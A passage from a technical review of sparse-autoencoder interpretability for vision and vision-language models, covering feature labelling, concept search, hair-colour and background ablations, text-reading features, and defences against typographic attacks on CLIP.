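Yet heat-map labels have a higher AUROC than masked ones in every comparison. This may be because AUROC can't detect this kind of mistake. If a branch feature is labelled "bird perched on a branch", the generated pictures contain branches, and the feature responds to them. A label with more context may even score higher, because the pictures then resemble the photographs in which the feature normally fires. IoU is better at detecting the mistake, because an outline of the bird doesn't overlap with the active patches on the branches. It is useful to report both measures because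 they miss different errors.

One can check a suspicious label by hand by finding or generating images that show only one of the two things the feature might detect. If the feature fires on a branch with no bird but not on a bird in the sky, the label should be "branch".

### Using several labels for one feature

Agreement between labelling methods is an easy-to-check sign of label quality. Ferrando and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each feature's steering label was to its top-image label. When they kept only features with similar labels, the top-image labels scored better on both tests with generated pictures. Someone with thousands of features could accept the labels that agree and inspect the rest.

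They also ranked each feature's three labels on all their measures and kept the best one. They then discarded features whose best label had an IoU below 0.2 or whose response to generated pictures was too weak. About 5,000 of the 7,690 features that ever fired remained, so roughly a third failed even with three attempts at a label. The IoU threshold of 0.2 is not strict, since a wrong label averages 0.138.

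Steering labels were chosen about as often as top-image labels, and were useful for simple visual properties such as textures. One steering label described a blurred background that gives a sense of depth. For such properties, the top images may share many objects that distract a labeller from the property.

Steering labels may improve with better language models. Ferrando and colleagues kept the encoder's features the same and replaced the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with the 12- and 27-billion versions. AUROC rose with each increase in size, even though the largest model was the one that reported a bird in a blank image.

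The method may work less well in the late language layers, where Zhang and colleagues trained their dictionary. They tried something similar with 100 object features at layer 25. They gave the model a white image, steered one feature at a time and asked what the image showed. The answer changed for only 11 features. The labels for the other 89 could still be right, because image positions in late layers often have little influence on the answer, but the top images are the only evidence for them.

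## Finding features for objects and their attributes

Finding out how a model represents buses, or the colour red, means starting from the concept and looking for its features, whereas labelling starts from a feature and looks for a description. Searching the labels for the word "bus" is a quick way to start, but it misses every bus feature whose label is wrong or too narrow. Comparing how strongly each feature fires on images with and without a bus is more reliable.

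### Searching with two sets of images

The search has five steps:

1. Collect images that contain the concept and images that don't, as alike as possible in every other way.
2. Split both sets into a search part and a test part.
3. Run the search images through the model and the SAE, and reduce each feature's activations to one number per image. The average over patches suits large objects, and the maximum suits small ones.
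4. Rank the features by how well this number separates the two sets.
5. Score the best features again on the test images, and report that second score.

For step 4, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, select every feature j whose average activation is higher with the concept A than without it, by more than a threshold τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\bar{A}}}[f_j(x)] + \tau$$

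They try values of τ between 0.000001 and 1 on validation images and use separate test images for the final result. The rule favours features with large activations. Suppose one feature's average activation rises from 20 on images without a bus to 21 on images with one, because street scenes contain more detail, while another's rises from 0 to 0.5. With τ = 0.8, the rule selects the first feature and misses the second, which is the only one specific to buses. Zhou instead ranks features by AUROC, which depends only on how the activations order the images, not on their size.

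The test images are essential because a dictionary has so many candidate features. If 10,000 features that vary at random, unrelated to buses, are searched using 50 images with buses and 50 without, their average AUROC will be 0.5, but the best will reach about 0.72 by luck. On new images, that feature's AUROC will fall back to about 0.5.

The choice of images without the concept matters just as much. A feature that separates buses from kittens may respond to streets, wheels or anything large, so trams and lorries make better negatives than kittens. Stevens and colleagues chose such negatives by hand for a CLIP feature that fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach. It does not fire on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag, which rules out "South America" and "flags" as labels. In DINOv2, they found a feature that also fires on Brazilian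 pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most show lamps. A feature that passes a small test should therefore also be tested on a large, general set of images.

It also helps to repeat the search on a second dictionary that differs only in its random seed. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five such dictionaries on SigLIP2, an image-text matcher similar to CLIP. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. That average was only 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 features with the highest average activation, which account for about 99% of all activation. A feature for a rare object will usually have a low average activation, so it may be missing from the second dictionary even if the first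 search was sound.

### How many features an object takes

Ideally, searching for an object would turn up a single feature for it. Rajaram and colleagues provide the best evidence on this for the language layers, using the 1,000 ImageNet classes as objects. They averaged LLaVA-NeXT's activations over all image positions and trained linear probes on the averages. The probes classified images about as well as classifiers built directly on image encoders trained without labels. But a probe can use all 4,096 numbers in each averaged vector, so its success doesn't show that a few features would be enough.

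To find out, they used the steering vectors from their earlier experiment, each of which is the difference between the average activations of two classes. They approximated each vector v by a weighted sum of decoder directions d, adjusting the weights c to minimise

$$L = 1 - \cos(v, \hat{v}) + \lambda R, \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i c_i d_i$$

where R measures how many weights are expected to differ from zero. Fewer than 100 features gave a good approximation, whereas random vectors were much harder to approximate. With only 20 features, the approximation steered the model's answers about as well as the original vector. Features with positive weights fired on images of the target class, and those with negative weights fired on images of the original class. The 20 features therefore cover two classes, perhaps ten for each.

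Random vectors are a weak baseline. The dictionary learned to reconstruct real activations, and a class vector is made from real activations, so the dictionary should approximate a class vector more easily than a random vector even if it has no features for objects. A fairer baseline would be the difference between the average activations for two random sets of photographs.

Using 20 features also doesn't rule out a single "pizza" feature. Photographs of pizza tend to include plates, tables and melted cheese, so the average over them does too, and some of the 20 features may represent the pizza's usual surroundings. Steering with only the most heavily weighted feature, then with the top two, five and ten, would show how much of the effect comes from the pizza itself.

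One object can also need several features because of feature splitting. In a wider dictionary, several narrower features often replace a single broad one, as Bricken and colleagues observed in 2023 when they compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same language model. The training loss encourages this. If double-decker buses produce the activation (1, 0.3) and single-deckers produce (1, −0.3), a dictionary with one "bus" direction, (1, 0), leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each. With a second feature, the SAE can give each kind of bus its own direction and reconstruct both exactly, still with one active feature per image. It could instead keep "bus" and add features for height, but every bus would then need two active features, making the representation less sparse.

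Splitting makes a search look less successful than it is. If half the buses in the test set are double-deckers, a feature that fires on all of them and on nothing else has an AUROC of only 0.75, because it is off both for the other buses and for images without a bus. If there are ten equally common kinds of bus, a perfect feature for one kind scores 0.55. A low score can therefore mean the feature is narrow rather than wrong. To find features for the other buses, one can repeat the search on the bus images where the best feature stays off, adding features until the score on the test images stops improving.

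### Features for whole categories

A feature can also be broader than the object someone is looking for. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "car" feature in DINOv2, the segmentation head stopped labelling the cars in a street scene and also stopped labelling a van.

Olson and colleagues tested whether such broad features match categories that people use. They trained an SAE on the CLS token at each of 40 layers of DINOv2 and noted which ImageNet classes each feature fires on. WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, then supplied the smallest category that contains all of those classes. The coverage of a feature is the share of the category that the feature responds to:

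$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes the feature fires on}}{\text{classes in the smallest category that contains them}}$$

A single unrelated class can sharply lower the coverage of an otherwise sensible feature. For example, ImageNet has two classes of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale. A feature that fires only on these two has a coverage of 2/2 = 1. If it also fires on submarines, the smallest category that contains all three might span nearly the whole dataset, and coverage would fall to about 3/1,000.

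Of the 491,520 features in the 40 dictionaries, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original dimensions. A feature that fires on just one class automatically gets a coverage of 1, so counting features that fire on several classes is more informative. At layer 36, 90 such features each covered a category completely, including features for sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. At layer 24, most features fired either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones.

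These category features exist but are rare, at about one feature in a thousand. The true share of meaningful broad features could be higher, since WordNet groups things by what they are rather than how they look. For example, a feature for striped animals would get low coverage because zebras and tigers are far apart in the hierarchy.

### Separating a colour from the object that has it

Attributes need a stricter search than objects because red never appears without a red thing. Consider three possible features and four kinds of image:

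| Feature | Red bus | Blue bus | Red cup | Blue cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | on | on | off | off |
| Red things | on | off | on | off |
| Red buses | on | off | off | off |

The "red", "bus" and "red bus" features all separate red buses from blue cups perfectly, so comparing those two sets can't identify the feature for red. Comparing red buses with blue buses holds the object fixed, which eliminates the "bus" feature but leaves the "red bus" feature. Comparing red buses with red cups eliminates the "red bus" feature, because a feature for red should fire equally on both objects. The search needs both comparisons, since a feature that fires equally on every photograph would also pass the second.

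The test images should show objects that did not appear in the search, such as lipstick or apples. Otherwise, a feature that responds only to red buses and red cups would pass as a feature for red. Some images should also show a blue object on a red background, to test whether the feature responds to the object's colour or to any red in the picture.

Recolouring a photograph is the most controlled way to fill the grid because the lighting, pose and background stay the same. Editing can leave traces that a feature might detect, but recolouring the photographs in both sets avoids this problem.

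Ordinary datasets rarely cover all combinations of objects and attributes evenly. Most fire engines are red and most bananas are yellow. In CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, blond hair is much more common among women than among men.

### Hair colour in CelebA and backgrounds in Waterbirds

Joseph and colleagues used this imbalance as a test. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may misjudge the gender of a blond man. They searched CLIP ViT-B/32 for features that are more active on photographs of blond people, set those features to zero and had CLIP classify gender. If the features represent hair colour, removing them should reduce these mistakes. The main measure was accuracy in the worst-classified of the four groups defined by gender and hair colour.

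They did the same with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines cut-out photographs of birds with pictures of land or water. CLIP had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the researchers suppressed features for the background. For both tasks, they chose the threshold τ in two ways. The strict version looks for the best overall and worst-group accuracy on the validation images. The relaxed version puts the worst group first and accepts a loss of up to 4% in the others. The table gives the best result of each kind:

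| Task | Version | Layer | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Unchanged CLIP | – | 92.78% | 77.78% |
| CelebA | Strict | 7 | 93.61% | 81.11% |
| CelebA | Relaxed | 9 | 94.72% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds | Unchanged CLIP | – | 68.81% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds | Strict | 2 | 68.99% | 24.61% |
| Waterbirds | Relaxed | 5 | 70.07% | 36.60% |

The published CelebA percentages fit a worst group of 180 photographs, of which CLIP classified 140 correctly before the change and 146 after the strict version. Six photographs is a small gain, especially for the best of many attempts. The consistency of the results is more convincing, since worst-group accuracy rose in 40 of the 58 combinations of layer and dictionary that the researchers tried in the strict version and fell in none. Zeroing random features didn't change it, and zeroing neurons selected by the same rule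 gained at most two photographs.

The Waterbirds results are weaker. In the strict version, no dictionary improved accuracy on the worst group in 7 of the 12 layers. Even the relaxed result of 36.6% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either the search found only some of the background features, or CLIP also confuses the birds for other reasons, such as the wording of the two class names.

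The CelebA features may also represent more than hair colour. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the search rule will also select features for female faces. These can't dominate the selected set, because removing many of them should harm gender classification, and accuracy rose. But Joseph and colleagues chose τ by its effect on gender accuracy, which favours selecting fewer such features whether or not the remaining ones represent blond hair. A direct test would be to check whether CLIP can still recognise blond hair after the ablation. Searching among men and women separately, and keeping only the features that separate blond from dark hair in both groups, would also apply the stricter design.

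Joseph and colleagues suggest that features spread over a whole image, such as backgrounds, are easiest to isolate in early layers, and local features, such as hair, in later layers. The layers that worked best in their two tasks fit this idea, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

### Markings that distinguish bird species

Stevens and colleagues looked at smaller traits. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, and a linear classifier that recognises 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, they highlighted the wing, and the SAE's most active feature there appeared to stand for blue feathers. After they suppressed it, the classifier predicted a Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They give three more examples of this kind:

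| Bird | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker, which has no blue plumage |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a gray chest |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wing bars but no red |

The results are persuasive because someone who knows birds could have predicted each new species from the missing trait. However, each result comes from a single photograph, and the researchers give no success rate. Suppressing the same features in every photograph of the relevant species would show how often the prediction changes as expected.

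The "blue feathers" feature might instead be a "blue jay" feature, since suppressing that would probably also make the classifier predict the next most similar species. Suppressing the feature on photographs of another blue bird, such as an indigo bunting, could settle this. The prediction should change only if the feature represents blue feathers. Photographs of blue cars would then show whether the feature also responds to blue things without feathers.

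### The distance between a worker and an excavator

Pictures also contain relations between objects. Zhou tested whether one relation, proximity, has its own feature, using construction scenes in which a worker stands near an excavator or far from it. Both versions of a scene show the same worker, cut out and pasted in two places, so only the position differs, which makes the design as strict as the colour grid. Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed a manual check, and most of the failures were because the worker was too small to identify. After repairs, the final set had 355 pairs.

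Zhou trained TopK dictionaries at five places in Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the projector, vision layer 27 and language layers 0, 15 and 21. Each had four times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, with K = 32, and explained 79.5% to 83.9% of the variance. The training set contained about 45,000 images of construction sites, excavators and everyday scenes. Zhou ranked the features on one part of the labelled data and scored the best ones on held-out data:

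| Concept | Place | AUROC of best single feature | AUROC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker present | Projector | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Excavator present | Vision layer 27 | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Worker near or far | Language layer 21 | 0.548 | 0.824 |

Each object has a fairly good feature, but the best feature for the relation does little better than guessing. If a fifth of the 710 images were held out, a random feature would score 0.548 or more about one time in six. Zhou concludes that many features represent the relation jointly and none represents it alone.

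That is plausible, but the information about distance may instead be in the roughly one fifth of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. To check, one could train a probe on all the SAE's features together. A score of about 0.82 would mean the information is spread over many features, while a score near 0.5 would mean the SAE has lost it. A wider SAE might also contain a distance feature that this one lacks.

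The comparison between objects and the relation also favors the objects, because their test was easier. Their labels come from 200 ordinary photographs, and all those without an excavator come from a collection about workers and their protective equipment. A feature that responds to the typical look of that collection could be mistaken for an excavator feature. The object probes detected a worker in 96.4% of 140 further photographs and an excavator in all of them, but every photograph contains both, so a probe that always predicted yes would have done at least as well.

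Zhou's data allow a fairer comparison because they include a version of each scene with no worker. Searching for features that separate this version from the one with a distant worker would test the "worker" feature as strictly as the relation. If the feature's AUROC stayed near 0.86, the contrast between objects and the relation would be much more convincing.

### Whether images and text share features

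A search with photographs of buses finds features for buses in images. The same features may or may not fire on the word "bus". Papadimitriou and colleagues examined this in four models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, by training dictionaries on image and caption vectors together. For each feature i with activation z, they computed a modality score:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

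A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one that fires equally on both scores 0.5. Nearly all features in all four models fired almost exclusively on either images or text.

This seems odd for models whose purpose is to match images with text. The explanation lies in the decoder directions. Many of them are almost perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text, so they mostly describe content. An image feature for buses and a text feature for buses can therefore point in similar directions even though they never fire on the same input. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a bridge score for image feature i and text feature j:

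$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average is over images paired with their own captions, and the second factor is the cosine similarity between the two features' decoder directions. The score is high when the features tend to fire together and have similar decoder directions.

Features that are active on most inputs can get a high bridge score even if they have nothing specific in common. If one feature has an activation of 1 on every image and another has an activation of 1 on every caption, the first factor of their score is 1. For two "bus" features that both have an activation of 3, but only on the 1% of image-caption pairs that show a bus, this factor is only 0.09. Subtracting the score computed with shuffled captions corrects for this. It lowers the first pair's value to 0 and leaves the bus pair's almost unchanged.

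Images and text may share more features in the language layers of LLaVA models, where human raters found more features with matching image and text meanings in later layers. Olson and colleagues report a similar impression from LLaVA-1.5. They asked the model to define a concept, such as a clock, without an image, and then to describe a photograph of one. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the most active features were the same in both cases. However, they took the activations for the photograph from the model's written response, so the overlap may be between two texts about clocks. Repeating the comparison with activations from the image positions would test whether those positions use the same features.

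## Features for written text in images

A vision-language model can receive the word "bus" through the prompt or through the pixels of a photographed sign. Reading text from pixels is called optical character recognition (OCR), and an OCR feature is one that responds to writing in an image. The term can mean three different things: that the feature detects the presence of writing, that it responds to a particular word, or that it helps the model transcribe the writing. A feature that fires on every shop sign carries no information about the shop's name, and one that fires only on "Barcelona" may still play no role when the model copies that word into its answer.

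### Tests for the three claims

Suppose a feature fires on a photograph of a wall with BUS painted on it. Four other inputs help to narrow down what it responds to:

| What the feature responds to | BUS in another font | CAT in the same font | A bus with no writing | "bus" typed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any writing in the image | on | on | off | off |
| The word BUS in the image | on | off | off | off |
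| The word in the image or the prompt | on | off | off | on |
| Buses, by picture or by name | on | off | on | on |
| One style of lettering | off | on | off | off |

A more similar word, such as BUN, is also worth testing. CAT shares no letters with BUS, so it can't distinguish a feature for the whole word BUS from one that needs only the letters B and U. BUN can, because it contains both letters. Testing whether a feature detects any writing also requires images of things that only resemble writing, such as barcodes, because the feature could instead be detecting dense dark strokes. The prompt test works only in the language layers, since CLIP's image encoder never processes the prompt.

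These tests show when a feature fires, but not whether it helps with transcription. One can test this by ablating the feature and asking the model to copy the sign. If the feature helps, the copy should get worse, while the model should still name the objects in the photograph correctly. With the feature still ablated, one can also ask the model to copy the same word typed in the prompt. If that fails too, the feature may serve copying in general, or the production of that particular word, rather than reading.

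### Text features reported in LLaVA-NeXT

Zhang and colleagues report a feature in LLaVA-NeXT labelled "Written words or phrase", which they list among the textures. Over its five top images, the label's IoU averages only 0.10. This score doesn't support the label, because even wrong labels averaged 0.138 in Ferrando and colleagues' dictionaries. The label may still be accurate, since the segmentation model might outline a whole signboard when the feature fires only on the letters. Five images of writing can't show whether the feature fires on all writing or only on, say, Latin capitals.

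Another feature, number 14, fires on pictures of people eating and on the word "hungry" in an image. It can fire when the image contains no writing, so it belongs with "buses, by picture or by name" in the table above. When the researchers clamped it to 50 and asked, without giving an image, for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about a greedy man who would do anything for money. They conclude that the feature connects eating with hunger and greed. However, this is a single story, and the greed in it has nothing to do with food. Establishing the connection would take more stories, including some with unrelated features clamped.

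Two more labels each name a single word, "Barcelona" on street signs (feature 257) and "Los" on traffic signs (feature 281). Street signs in one city also have similar shapes, colours and surroundings, so the features may respond to more than the word. A feature that responds only to the word "Barcelona" would fire when it appears on a T-shirt, but not when the same kind of street sign reads "Valencia". Testing feature 257 on a view of Barcelona with no writing would show whether it represents the city.

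### The Bolivia question

Zhang and colleagues used the "Barcelona" and "Los" features to change LLaVA-NeXT's answer to a question from HallusionBench, a benchmark for hallucinations and visual illusions. The question is about a map of part of South America: "According to the image, does Bolivia cover part of the Amazon Basin?" The benchmark's answer is no, because the map doesn't show Bolivia. The model originally answered yes, which is true of the real Bolivia, so it may have relied on what it learned in training.

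To find out which features favoured "yes", the researchers took the model's scores for the two answers and computed their difference, d = u(yes) − u(no). The influence of feature j at token i is the change in d when that feature is set to zero at that token:

$$I(i,j) = d_{\text{zeroed}} - d_{\text{original}}$$

With this definition, a feature that favours "yes" has a negative influence, because d falls without it. An exact calculation needs one run of the model for every active feature on every token. With 2,880 visual tokens and 256 active features on each, that would be about 737,000 runs for one question. The researchers therefore used the gradient of d with respect to the activation z, which gives all the influences at once:

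$$I(i,j) \approx -z_{ij}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial z_{ij}}$$

This is accurate only if d changes roughly in a straight line as the activation falls to zero.

The ten features that most favoured "yes" at the image positions were active mainly on writing, such as the legend and country names. In the question, "Bolivia" contributed most to "yes", and "Amazon Basin" also contributed. The researchers concluded that the model finds the right parts of the map, but that the question's wording leads it to answer from prior knowledge. They guessed that clamping OCR features would shift its focus from the question to the writing in the image.

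Clamping either the "Barcelona" or the "Los" feature replaced a confident wrong answer with a hedged one. With "Barcelona" clamped to a high value, the model's answer was that the map doesn't show Bolivia "in its entirety" and that it was unclear whether the whole country was on it. With "Los" clamped, the answer was that the map doesn't specifically indicate whether Bolivia covers part of the basin, followed by the start of an explanation of where Bolivia is known to lie. Zhang and colleagues write that clamping "Los" leads the model to conclude that Bolivia is absent, but the printed answer contains no such conclusion.

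Their explanation is that the model came to rely more on the writing in the image, but their own attribution results count against this. The features on the map's labels already pushed the model towards "yes", so relying on them more should have strengthened the wrong answer. In answering "Los", the model also went back to general knowledge, which the clamping was meant to make less important. The SAE sits at layer 25 of 32, so clamping could redirect attention only in the last seven layers. Measuring the model's attention to the map's labels with and without the clamp would test the explanation directly.

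The change could also have simpler explanations. Clamping almost any feature hard enough might make the model hedge. Some of the change may come from reconstruction error, because the procedure also replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The meaning of the words could matter too, since both occur in Spanish place names and the question is about a Spanish-speaking country. The main paper reports no control feature for this question and doesn't give the clamping value.

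A stronger experiment would also clamp a feature for French fries and one for an English word such as STOP, and include a run with the reconstruction but no clamping. It would use many maps, half of which show the country in question. On that half, clamping a feature that improves reading should preserve correct "yes" answers, while clamping one that only makes the model less likely to answer "yes" would turn some of them into errors.

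### Suppressing text features in CLIP

CLIP allows a clearer test because it is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a misleading word added to a photograph, such as "tiger", makes the model classify the image as that word instead of the object shown. If OCR features cause the mistake, suppressing them should restore the correct classification.

Joseph and colleagues searched the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 for features that respond to written text. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and made a copy of each with a misleading word added. The two sets differ only in the added word, so the comparison is much better controlled than their search for blond hair. They used the same selection rule as for hair colour, with τ = 1, and also included every feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected feature. Random directions in 768 dimensions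 typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, so 0.2 is well above chance. But it still corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, so some of the extra features may have little to do with writing.

The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 features. Suppressing them lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. The researchers then tested this defence on three sets of typographic attacks: RTA-100, PAINT and a set by Materzyńska and colleagues. They compared it with Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui that leaves the image encoder unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name in the text.

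| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Suppressing SAE features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Used alone, the feature suppression method of Joseph and colleagues beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, and only by 0.01. That lead amounts to about one photograph, because PAINT has only 100 or so, judging by the percentages reported in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance against typographic attacks in their abstract, but in their results section they more cautiously describe the method as competitive on the other two sets. Using both defences gives a clear gain on the Materzyńska set, probably because they act on different encoders.

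The gain from 0.54 to 0.79 is good evidence that writing affects CLIP's classifications through some of the 495 features. The features were found using artificially added words, but suppressing them also worked on attacks made by other groups, so they probably aren't specific to one way of drawing text. However, the set may mix features for any writing with features for particular words, and the published comparison doesn't include suppressing 495 random features. It also doesn't test transcription, which CLIP can't do. The nearest equivalent would be to test whether suppressing the features makes CLIP worse at matching a picture of a word with the word itself.

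### Defences that act on attention heads

Researchers can also find CLIP's text-reading parts without training a dictionary. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to every position, multiplies each position's vector, called a value, by its weight, and adds the results. Liu and colleagues score the heads in the last fifth of CLIP's layers by how much they draw on text in the image.

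Instead of learned features, they use random directions in each head's output space. For a direction u, let A_j be the head's attention to patch j, and let V_j measure how far that patch's value points along u. The head's output along u is then F = Σ A_j V_j. Raising the attention score s_j of one patch changes it by

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

For three patches with attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and V = 2, 0 and 0, F is 1 and the three effects are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so only the first patch supports the direction. The researchers add words to images at known places and compare the positive effects for patches that contain writing with those for other patches. They average the result over many directions and images to score each head. By default, they select heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. The search uses 1,280 images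 and takes less than a minute on one GPU.

Dyslexify, a 2025 method by Hufe and colleagues, chooses which attention heads to suppress by how much of their attention goes to writing. It suppresses a head by directing all of the CLS token's attention to the CLS token itself, so that the token receives nothing from the image patches through that head. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over five CLIP models.

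| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Heads found with random directions | 71.7% | 74.7% | 78.7% |

The comparison restricts Dyslexify to a small set of images. With far more images, its developers reported averages of 68.5%, 72.2% and 70.7%, which are still lower than the new method's. In ViT-L/14, however, Defense-Prefix does better than the new method on PAINT and the Materzyńska set. Liu and colleagues also count how often CLIP gives the written word as its answer, a more direct measure of the attack's effect than accuracy. In ViT-H/14 on RTA-100, that rate fell from 42.0% to 14.4%.

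Random directions are therefore enough to find heads that are useful to suppress, and a successful defence does not prove that a dictionary was needed. We can't tell from these numbers whether heads or SAE features are better targets, because the two research groups used different CLIP models.

The same group did train a dictionary in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The dictionary is a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a later activation instead of reconstructing its input. It has a separate encoder for each attention head and predicts what all the heads in a layer together add to the residual stream.

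The transcoder's features are either object features, which fire on images that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, or text features, which fire on images that share only similar writing. One text feature responds to both "Tamron" and "Tabor". These words share several letters but are unrelated in meaning, so the feature probably responds to letter shapes. That would make it more specific than a feature for any writing but less specific than a feature for one word.

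Liu and colleagues use this difference to find text-reading heads. Their Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's image space, between the images that activate a feature. Text features score low for the same reason that the monosemanticity score undervalues a STOP feature. An incoherent feature would also score low, so it helps that they use a second measure based on the patches with writing.

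Suppressing the identified heads improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%. A refined version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without writing, which brings the loss on ordinary images close to zero. Both versions suppress whole heads, so the results don't test the individual features in them. To test the "Tamron" feature, one could suppress it alone and see whether attacks with that word fail while attacks with other words still succeed.

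So far, the gains are much smaller in models that generate text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack*, Liu and colleagues zeroed text-reading heads in the vision encoders of seven Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models. Accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points, for example from 70.1% to 71.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Many models that generate text have no CLS token, so they chose heads by their effect on the first patch token. This method may have missed heads that add information about letters to other patches, where the language layers could still use it.

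### How language layers copy letters from an image

Language layers also have attention heads that read text. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* by turning long texts into images, each with a number or a sentence hidden in it, and asking models to retrieve the hidden part. A head scores a hit when the model writes a correct token and the head's strongest attention is on a patch that overlaps the answer. A head counts as an OCR head if it scores hits on more than a tenth of the answer's tokens on average, and does so in at least a tenth of the 1,200 tests.

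The researchers then masked 20 heads at a time in Qwen2-VL-7B. They compared OCR heads with retrieval heads, which copy information from text in the prompt. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer:

| Masked heads | Questions about document images (DocVQA) | Questions about text in the prompt (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
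| Retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| Random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |

OCR heads matter for text in images but hardly at all for text in the prompt. An OCR feature should ideally show the same pattern in an ablation test. In InternVL2-8B, masking OCR heads lowered the DocVQA score from 39.1 to 24.2, while masking random heads lowered it only to 38.3. Baek and colleagues also hid single characters in the images and found that characters with similar shapes activate the same heads. For example, "1" and "i" share four of their top five heads.

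One study concludes that OCR heads and retrieval heads are distinct groups. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. They had Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and compared the top 20 heads for each task with the top 20 for copying from a text prompt. On average, 73.3% of the heads were the same.

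OCR heads and retrieval heads overlap more than Baek and colleagues' conclusions suggest. They measure overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in at least one of the groups. Across their models, there were on average about 1.91 times as many OCR heads as retrieval heads. If that ratio holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, its similarity of 0.347 means that about 75 of every 100 retrieval heads are also OCR heads. The similarity is only 0.133 for InternVL2-8B, so the case for separate groups is stronger in that model.

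The ablation results differ more. When Huangfu and colleagues removed the top 20 text-transcription heads from Qwen2-VL-2B, recall on the text-copying task fell from 0.91 to 0.36. Removing OCR heads from the 7B model had a much smaller effect on text questions. Twenty heads are a larger share of the smaller model, and exact copying may depend on these heads more than answering questions does. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing 27 such heads lowered recall only from 1.00 to 0.97. Removing the shared heads harmed object detection no more than removing random heads did, so the heads don't seem necessary for vision in general.

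Huangfu and colleagues also tested what the shared heads copy. They made 184 pairs of text images that differ in a single character. Just before Qwen2-VL wrote that character for one image, they replaced the values at the character's patches with those from the other image, but left the attention unchanged.

| What they replaced | Shift towards B's character |
|---|---|
| Values at the character's patches, in the shared heads | 4.476 |
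| The same values, in random heads | 0.658 |
| Values at unrelated patches, in the shared heads | 0.004 |

The shift is the change in the score of B's character relative to A's. When the model writes a character, the heads therefore carry information about it from its own patches. The swap wasn't enough to make the model prefer B's character, so other parts of the model must carry this information too.

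Most of these heads seem to stay the same when a model is trained for OCR. After the two Qwen models were fine-tuned on OCR, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads for each task were the same as before. Qwen2-VL was fine-tuned lightly, with 12,000 examples and small adjustments to the weights, so longer training could change more. But the top heads are also essential in dedicated OCR models. In GLM-OCR, ablating the heads for tables lowered the table score (1 is perfect) by 0.903, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.032.

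### Comparing images with text-free copies

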